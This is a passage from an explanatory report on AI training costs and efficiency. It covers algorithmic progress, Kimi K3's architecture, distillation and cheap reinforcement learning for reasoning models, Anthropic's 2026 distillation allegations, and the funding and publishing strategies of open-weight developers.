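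In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced these gains. The earlier work implied a total improvement of about 22,000-fold over the period. They removed important inventions one at a time from small models and found that those they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions, which they surveyed in published work, added less than another tenfold. That left most of the 22,000-fold improvement unexplained.

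They found much of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a modest advantage over the older LSTM design in small models, but the advantage grows with the amount of computing. Extrapolating to large models brought the total gain to 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. If they are right, the eight-month halving time is an average over a few large changes and many small ones, and developers of small models have gained far less than it suggests. That caveat matters less for a company like DeepSeek, whose training runs are large enough to get most of the gains that depend on scale. But the average is a weak basis for forecasts, because the switch to transformers was a one-time gain.

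Both studies measure text prediction, so they leave out most of what post-training adds. Epoch AI's later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, uses a broader measure that combines many tests into a single capability scale. It finds efficiency improving faster than the earlier estimates, though broadly in line with them. In Epoch AI's own table, DeepSeek-V3.2, released six months after the updated R1, used about 5% more training compute and scored 4.3 points higher on the capabilities index.

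This pace explains only a little of the roughly tenfold gap in training compute between closed and open models of similar ability. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the three months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the updated R1 explain a factor of 1.3, but the actual ratio was about eight. The nearly six months between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 explain a factor of about 1.6, but the actual ratio was eleven. The rest must have other causes, which could include errors in the FLOP estimates, strengths of closed models that the index misses, and the use of stronger models' outputs as training data.

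### Kimi K3

The clearest recent claim about efficiency is in Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report published with the model's weights in July. It describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and claims "an approximately 2.5x improvement in overall scaling efficiency over Kimi K2". According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, this means that K3's design and training recipe reach the same validation loss as K2's with about 2.5 times fewer FLOP. K2 came out a year before K3, so the claim implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every nine months, close to the historical average.

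Much of the new design concerns attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. K3 accepts texts of up to a million tokens. In 69 of its 93 layers, it uses Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each new token. Computation then grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the summary loses detail. The other 24 layers use full attention with compressed memory, based on DeepSeek's technique, so the model can still find an exact earlier passage.

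K3 also changes how information passes between layers. In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes the contribution of early layers. K3 instead lets each layer draw selectively on blocks of earlier layers. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026), this design needed 20% less computing to train to the same performance as a standard model in Moonshot's earlier experiments, which would be a gain of a factor of 1.25. If that carries over to K3 and the gains multiply, everything else together contributed a factor of two.

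The third change is to the experts. K3 has 896 per layer and uses 16 for each token, twice as many as K2 uses, which would normally double the data travelling between chips. Moonshot avoided this by halving the length of the vector that each expert receives. K2 sends 8 × 7,168 numbers per token in each layer and K3 sends 16 × 3,584, the same total, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to K3's pretraining. But K3 has about 50% more layers, so its overall traffic still grew. To balance the experts, Moonshot also replaced DeepSeek's fixed adjustments with a calculation that sets each expert's bias directly from the distribution of scores.

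Outsiders can check much of this because Moonshot published the weights, the full specification and some of its training software. It did not publish the training data, the number of training tokens, the number or type of chips, or the chip-hours. Without these, nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison with K2 or work out what K3 cost. The 2.5 figure also combines the effects of changes in architecture, data and training settings, and it measures only text prediction. A model that predicts text 2.5 times more efficiently isn't necessarily 2.5 times cheaper to train to a given level in programming or biology.

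Other developers can use the methods without the missing information. The South Korean model A.X K2 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* cites Moonshot's published findings on its own K2 model as a reason for using 64 attention heads.

### Why the frontier still gets more expensive

The largest training runs have meanwhile become more expensive. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of training the most computing-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, counting energy and a share of the hardware's price. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

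There is no contradiction, because the two trends concern different models. Suppose that the best model in a given year costs $100 million to train, that better methods halve the cost of matching it every eight months, and that leading developers increase their spending 2.4-fold a year:

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching the original model | $100 million | $35 million | $12.5 million |
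| Cost of a new frontier model | $100 million | $240 million | $576 million |

After two years, a company that matches the original model spends 1/46 of what the leader spends on its newest model. Better methods account for a factor of eight, and the remaining factor of 5.8 arises because the leader is paying for a much stronger model.

The first row usually matters more for safety. If a model becomes dangerous once it can, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen, that threshold stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls. Rising costs at the frontier limit who can reach a new capability first, but they don't keep others from reaching capabilities the frontier has already passed.

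Newer figures mostly fit the upward trend. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $850 million at the price per FLOP that DeepSeek reported for V3. GPT-5 is an exception, since its final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Developers known for cheap training are also scaling up. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about three times as much pretraining compute as V3.

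Kimi K3 probably follows both trends. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters, so it would need 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same number of tokens. Its pretraining could have used less compute than K2's only if Moonshot trained it on fewer than 4.8 trillion tokens, which is very unlikely given that DeepSeek used more than 30 trillion for V4. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes Moonshot's reason for using more compute. Open-weight developers had kept refining their post-training while their base models stayed at around a trillion parameters, and Moonshot argued that the gap to the strongest closed models would widen unless pretraining grew too.

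## Building on an existing model: distillation and low-cost reinforcement learning

Instead of pretraining a reasoning model, a developer can download someone else's published model and add reasoning to it for between a few dollars and a few thousand. The usual method is distillation, which may also explain some of the gap in training compute between closed and open models that better training methods don't account for.

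### From worked solutions to a smaller model

To distil a reasoning model, a developer collects worked solutions from a stronger model (the teacher), usually throws out those with wrong answers, and fine-tunes a weaker model (the student) on the rest. As in pretraining, the student learns from every token, so a 5,000-token solution gives it 5,000 small corrections, whereas in reinforcement learning a whole attempt gets a single score.

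*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek collected the roughly 800,000 examples it used to train R1. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct attempts. Where no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also dropped solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 worked solutions, nearly all in mathematics and programming. The other examples covered tasks such as writing and translation. The full set has about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3.

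DeepSeek then used the same examples to fine-tune six smaller models, which it released with R1. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to any of the six afterwards. For comparison, it trained one of the same starting models, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
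|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The reinforcement learning run lasted more than 10,000 steps with 512 attempts in each, so the model generated over five million solutions, yet it still scored about 26 points below the distilled version on AIME. Fine-tuning the same model with two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which comes to $3,000 to $4,000 at the price per FLOP that DeepSeek reported for V3. That estimate excludes the cost of the teacher model, such as R1, which has to be built before others can train on its solutions. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that further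 advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Training the student models required only R1's text. Epoch AI points out that distillation originally meant training on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which outsiders seldom see. Anyone who can query a model can collect its answers, so a closed model can also serve as a teacher.

### Three cheap models from early 2025

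NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Sky-T1* in early January 2025, before R1 came out. The team collected solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rewrite them in a tidy format. After discarding wrong answers, it had 17,000 examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $450. The model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, slightly above the 40.0% of o1-preview, an early version of o1. On graduate-level science questions it scored 56.8%, far below o1-preview's 75.2%.

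Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did better on AIME with far fewer examples. They gathered 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models answer them. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model that NovaSky used took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when the program running the model blocked it from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work.

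Only 53.6% of those 1,000 solutions were correct, which suggests that the student already had the mathematics from pretraining and learned from the examples to work at length and check its work. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws this conclusion from the result, calling reasoning ability "latent in pretrained weights". Training on all 59,000 examples helped little more, but training on 1,000 examples chosen at random, or only for their length, gave much worse results than the selected 1,000.

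Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning without a teacher model in *TinyZero*. Within days of R1's release, they had trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on multiplication and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 20 can make 35 as 20 + 3 × 5. A program can check any answer instantly. The model began to search through combinations and verify its own results, and the team put the cost of repeating this at under $30. The experiment reproduced R1-Zero's behaviour on two narrow tasks but did not produce a general reasoning model.

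The AIME scores are rough. The exam has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the two teams got scores of 16.7% and 26.7% for the same unmodified Qwen model.

Fifty dollars more than covers the chip time for training s1, which took about seven chip-hours, or $21 at $3 an hour. But s1 started from a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained and given away. Pretraining a dense model of that size on as many tokens as V3 would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $4.8 million at V3's price per FLOP. (This is an illustration, not Alibaba's actual bill.) Sky-T1 started from the same free model, and TinyZero from a smaller one. Sky-T1 and s1 were also trained on solutions generated by other companies' reasoning models, and the price of the final run excludes generating them.

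The starting model also has to be good enough. NovaSky saw only modest gains with 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, whose output was often repetitive. DeepSeek had the same trouble when it first tried reinforcement learning on 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models. So $50 can make a good downloaded model competent at competition mathematics, but s1 still scored 18 points below o1 on both AIME and graduate-level science. The experiments also provide little evidence about fields without checkable answers.

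### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If 1,000 examples are enough, and nearly half of them are wrong, perhaps the reasoning stage teaches a model very little. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt:

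chance of solving it within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model has that 2% chance on each of two problems, and reinforcement learning raises the first to 80% and lowers the second to zero. The average chance of success on a single attempt rises from 2% to 40%, but the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 50%.

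Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming and visual problems. Because bad reasoning can reach a right answer by luck, the researchers also read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such grade-school word problems.

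Part of the explanation is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore gets no help with problems that are slightly too hard for it.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives too much credit for lucky guesses. The criticism is fair for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer within 1,024 tries. Wen and colleagues rescored the attempts, accepting one only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning beat its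 base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

They also explained why rewarding only correct answers should improve reasoning. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so it earns higher scores on average. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the rest. GRPO then gives the sound attempts an average score of about +1.46 and the unsound ones about −0.36, so training shifts the model towards sound reasoning even though the checking program evaluates only the answers.

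The recount depends heavily on an 8-billion-parameter model that judged the reasoning, though the researchers checked the model's reliability by hand. Luck also doesn't explain the programming results well, because programs that pass all their tests are rarely guesses.

Later experiments support a position between the two. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but longer training modestly improved reasoning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned through reinforcement learning to produce a family of arithmetic patterns that researchers had removed from the Countdown training puzzles. The base model could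 write those patterns but very rarely used them on the right puzzle. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises related work by Yuan and colleagues, whose models knew two functions separately and learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the output of the other.

At the scale of these experiments, then, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, and it sometimes combines skills the model had separately. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. The difference between a more reliable skill and a new one may not matter much to someone using the model. A user who can't recognise the right answer gains nothing if it turns up once in fifty attempts, so a model trained to give it four times out of five has in effect gained an ability.

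Distillation is less limited, because a teacher can supply solutions that the student would never have found. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved well more problems than its base model, however many attempts they allowed. A few teacher solutions may be enough. Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of their ability, followed this with reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone.

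*Select and Improve* (2026) offers similar evidence. Researchers fine-tuned models on examples of forward reasoning, backward reasoning or both, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models got better at using the strategies in their examples, but those shown only one didn't discover the other.

The two methods therefore work well together, and much low-budget reinforcement learning starts from a distilled model. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) describes training DeepSeek's smallest distilled model on four A40 chips. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a distilled model of the same size to 39.3% on AIME, about ten points above DeepSeek's model.

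### Where distilled models fall short

Distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. R1's smallest student beats GPT-4o by nearly 20 points on AIME but trails it by 16 on both graduate-level science and programming. The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95% of R1's score on the MATH problems but only 69% of its score on graduate-level science. Science questions probably require more facts, and a small model can store fewer of them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, also tend to do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

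Training a model on one skill can also damage others. When NovaSky added programming examples to its mathematics set, the model's AIME score fell from 43.3% to 36.7% and recovered only after the team added harder problems of both kinds. Cai and colleagues warn that full-scale distillation can make a student model forget earlier abilities if the developer doesn't carefully control the mixture of training data.

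Epoch AI adds that developers may tune distilled models to particular tests, so their test scores can overstate their abilities. It would be surprised if a student model could match the broad abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size. Learning to act in many environments also typically takes large-scale trial and error, which a developer has to organise itself.

### The allegations of February 2026

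On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its closed model, Claude, without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
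|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, tool use |

If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, not just provide them, and used the grades as the reward in another model's reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

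Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that it had correctly identified the three companies, based on account and network records. It did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check them. It competes with these companies, and it used the same post to argue for restricting chip exports to China. It also said that their progress depended "in significant part" on what they took from American models, but did not report how much any model had improved. On safety, it argued that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since examples chosen to teach programming would contain few refusals, but Anthropic reported no test of it.

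Anthropic called distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" but objected to competitors using it without permission. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, described the accusation as part of a long-running debate over how to distinguish fraud from standard industry practice. Google has a similar complaint. Fast Company Middle East reported an allegation that one actor had prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times to find out how it worked.

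DeepSeek had already addressed a related suspicion, that V3 had learned from OpenAI's models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's researchers wrote that V3's base model trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. They acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and that V3 may have learned from these indirectly. They said they had not deliberately included such data in the last phase of pretraining. The statement covers only pretraining and predates Anthropic's accusation, so it doesn't establish what DeepSeek did with Claude.

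The same paper has better evidence that reasoning can develop without copying. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, and the resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. Reasoning-model outputs on the web can't explain that gain, because Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The score is still far below R1's 79.8%.

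The alleged volumes are a poor guide to how much the companies gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth as many as the examples in R1's distillation set, but s1 needed only 1,000 examples. For MiniMax, Epoch AI estimates about 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That total is more than 20 times the size of R1's set, and Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

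### How much of the catching up it explains

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considered how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up with them. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI found distillation the most convincing explanation, because the leaders benefit from new and copied methods too. Its "weak" guess was that distillation reduces the computing a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

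Epoch AI admits that the evidence for that guess is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model probably has several times fewer parameters. The performance gap between the two is much wider on some other tests.

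In the closest comparisons between closed and open models, ordinary progress in training methods left a six- or seven-fold difference in training compute unexplained. A several-fold saving from distillation could account for most of that difference. It could also account for much less if the FLOP estimates or the capability index are inaccurate.

Distillation is also consistent with the way open models have followed closed ones closely without passing them. SemiAnalysis found that the time open models take to catch up with the first closed model has halved with each generation. It attributed this to rivals working out the leader's key advances, and said distillation makes secrets even harder to keep. On Epoch AI's index, the delay has averaged four months since January 2026. A developer that relied only on distillation would have to wait for each new teacher model, so it would be unlikely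 to take the lead.

Closed developers could respond by hiding their models' reasoning. This would make distillation harder, and Anthropic's report that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning suggests the hidden steps are valuable. But the final answers are still useful as training examples, and a model that hides its reasoning can grade another model's work. Newcomers can also distill open-weight models such as R1, which shows its full reasoning.

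Keeping the best models from the public, or offering them only to selected customers, would probably do more to limit distillation. Epoch AI lists this among the limits on distillation, since a competitor can't collect answers from a model it can't access. The competitor would have to rely on older teachers and its own reinforcement learning, and its disadvantage in computing would matter more. But the leading developer would lose sales, and competitors could still distill from any weaker model it continued to sell. Withholding new models also wouldn't remove the abilities that open-weight models already have, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep distilling from it.

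## Who can now build reasoning models, and who publishes the weights

Someone with a few thousand dollars can make a reasoning model by starting from another developer's published weights. But the strongest open-weight models come from about ten companies, most of which have billions of dollars. What an organization can build depends mainly on how many stages of training it has to pay for.

### What each budget buys

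| Rough cost | What it buys | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| $20 to $4,000 | Fine-tuning a downloaded model on a stronger model's solutions | The teams behind s1 and Sky-T1, and thousands of others |
| $100,000 to $1 million | Reinforcement learning on a large existing base model | DeepSeek, for R1 |
| $5 million to $20 million | One final pretraining run for a new base model | DeepSeek, the South Korean A.X K2 project |
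| Hundreds of millions of dollars a year, or more | A laboratory that keeps producing competitive models | MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek |

The costs of single projects cover only chip time for the final runs, while the yearly figure includes research.

Adapting a downloaded model is by far the most common of these. Uploads of fine-tuned models to Hugging Face peaked at nearly 6,000 in April 2025, according to a Stanford chart in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Most of that year's new fine-tuned models started from a Chinese base model, usually Alibaba's or DeepSeek's. Many are probably minor variants that few people use, but some companies sell products built this way. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, has said it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Gordon's *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek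 are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026). Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, has started building on Kimi K3, according to *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu.

Serious reinforcement learning on a large model costs more, but still far less than pretraining. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on it for R1. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many active parameters as R1, so the same amount of reinforcement learning would cost about $800,000 at the same chip price. This stage can be enough for a new release. According to Huxiu, Z.ai developed GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 without changing the base model, by adding longer tasks, more kinds of task and more reinforcement learning. But Z.ai already had the staff and training tasks, which an outsider with the same chips would have to find.

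A newcomer to AI research can now train a base model, at least if it is already a very large company. Meituan, best known in China for delivering food, released a 1.6-trillion-parameter model called LongCat-2.0 and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese-made processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Gordon that this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022", when US chip controls began. Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, puts Meituan's claimed cluster at 50,000 chips, about 24 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

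Building reasoning models repeatedly is much harder than building one. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million and spent $296.9 million on research and development, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). The company attributed much of the increase in that spending to cloud computing for training, because it was releasing new models more often.

### The access effect and the performance effect

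Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, asked how falling training costs change the balance between rich and poor developers. They describe a model's performance with two functions, one inside the other:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The inner function, f_h, converts dollars into arithmetic operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, f_a, converts operations into performance and improves as training methods get better. Because both improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers benefit from this too, so they find new capabilities first and can stay ahead while others catch up to what they could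 do earlier.

The estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a fixed performance halves every eight months gives an idea of the waiting times:

months to wait = 8 × log₂(leader's computing ÷ follower's computing)

Suppose a leading laboratory spends $1 billion on the first model with some new capability. If chip prices stay the same, a company that can spend $100 million has to wait 27 months to match it, a research group with $1 million more than six years, and an individual with $10,000 about eleven years. Cheaper chips would shorten all these waits somewhat. By the time the company catches up, the leader's $1 billion buys what $10 billion would have bought at the start.

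This simple version of the argument assumes that everyone's spending stays the same, that everyone has the same methods, and that people can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions later in the paper, and the events of 2025 and 2026 show why they needed to.

Spending now favours the leading developers far more than it did. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. The effect on performance shows in results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, the open-weight model it released on 1 December. On programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it had kept out of the training data, Ergo scored 65.4%. It beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8%), but was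 well behind the current generation, GPT-6 Astra (80.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3%). Amazon designed and ran this test of its own model, so the exact margins deserve some caution.

Open-weight developers have caught up much faster than efficiency gains alone would predict. They have been training comparable models with roughly a tenth of the computing, which should put them 27 months behind. Even at the fast end of Ho and colleagues' range, where the requirement halves every five months, they should be 17 months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Distillation and the spread of methods between companies probably account for part of the difference. Pilz and colleagues expected leading developers to keep their best methods secret, which would widen the gap, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have published many of theirs.

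The assumption that people use only models they train themselves matters most for individuals. In practice, they get a capability on the day someone publishes the weights, rather than last, after many years, as the simple argument implies. Pilz and colleagues treat publishing weights as a separate route and warn that it causes "irreversible proliferation". For a person with little money, a few companies' decisions about publishing therefore matter far more than the price of a training run.

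### The publishers and their money

| Developer | Recent open-weight model | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | $7.4 billion funding round, then a reported $15 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About $7.5 billion raised in 2026 by August |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Hong Kong listing and later share and bond sales |
| MiniMax | M3.1 Flash | Hong Kong listing |
| Alibaba | Qwen family | Online shopping and cloud computing |
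| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 4 | Private investors |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | Private investors and sales of closed models |
| Amazon | Ergo | Online shopping and cloud computing |

This list leaves out, among others, Google's open-weight family and Inkling, the first model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, published in July 2026. OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models closed, as Scientific American points out, so open weights are a secondary product for them. The best models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are usually open.

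DeepSeek, long known as a low-budget outsider, now has billions of dollars in outside funding. According to The Information, it relied entirely on the personal wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model prompted it to look for outside money. Its first outside round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to an investor's regulatory filing cited in Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). In October it raised another $15 billion, nearly twice its original target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

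Liang kept control of DeepSeek after its first outside funding round. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that most investors got no voting rights and can't sell for five years. China's state-backed AI fund was the exception, investing directly and keeping its vote. Under these terms, private investors would struggle to make DeepSeek stop publishing its models, while the Chinese state has at least a formal say.

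Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. By October it was valued at about $50 billion and was preparing to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026). Z.ai had revenue of $106 million in 2025. It raised about 4 billion yuan when it listed in January 2026, another 27 billion yuan in July and $5 billion in September, for a total of nearly $10 billion.

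The research firm Rhodium estimates, according to Huxiu, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together took in about 9 billion yuan of private investment in 2025 and raised 179 billion yuan (about $26 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 figure also includes share sales on the stock market. The main open-weight developers were therefore raising around twenty times as much money as before, even though training methods had become cheap.

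Chinese developers still have much less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, as equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a capital cost of $6.4 billion. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Domestic chips won't close that gap soon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it in usable form as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's chips would then supply about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

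Comparing single sites can mislead, because a company can use several at once. Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips, and a White House official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted ones. More importantly, the gap in computing power limits a developer's ability to advance beyond the best existing models much more than its ability to catch up with them. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours. If that work could be spread efficiently across all of Horinger, it would take about a day and a half.

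### Why companies publish

The shortage of computing power makes publishing weights more attractive, according to Kyle Chan, though it doesn't fully explain the strategy, as Scientific American points out. Chan argues that other firms' servers can spread a model further than Moonshot's own, and he seems to be right. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave now compete to offer new open models as soon as they come out, according to Huxiu. In one week of July 2026, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that American firms used through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many models. Developers who shop around for models are overrepresented there, so the share among all businesses is probably much lower. Chan adds that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to its own servers after other companies start hosting K3.

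Gordon reports that a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model, $15 from Kimi K3 and $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A company that runs downloaded weights itself pays only for chips and electricity. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, developers offer these terms in the hope that a large user base will eventually pay for cloud and support services.

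Some customers mainly want control, which Amazon gives as a reason for publishing Ergo. They can keep the model on their own machines or adapt it using private data. Amazon also rents out servers, so it can earn money from people who run the model without charging them for the weights. Governments are even more concerned about control. In June 2026 American officials briefly cut off some foreign users' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 a few days later in a post where it argued that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". The company has been courting governments that want a model they can run in their own countries.

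Chinese policy also favors open release. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Part of the motive is domestic. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that free models help with this by making AI cheap to use in factories, logistics and robotics. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judge that government support has played a substantial role in the models' success but is not the only cause, and warn that this support may not last.

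### Usage without revenue

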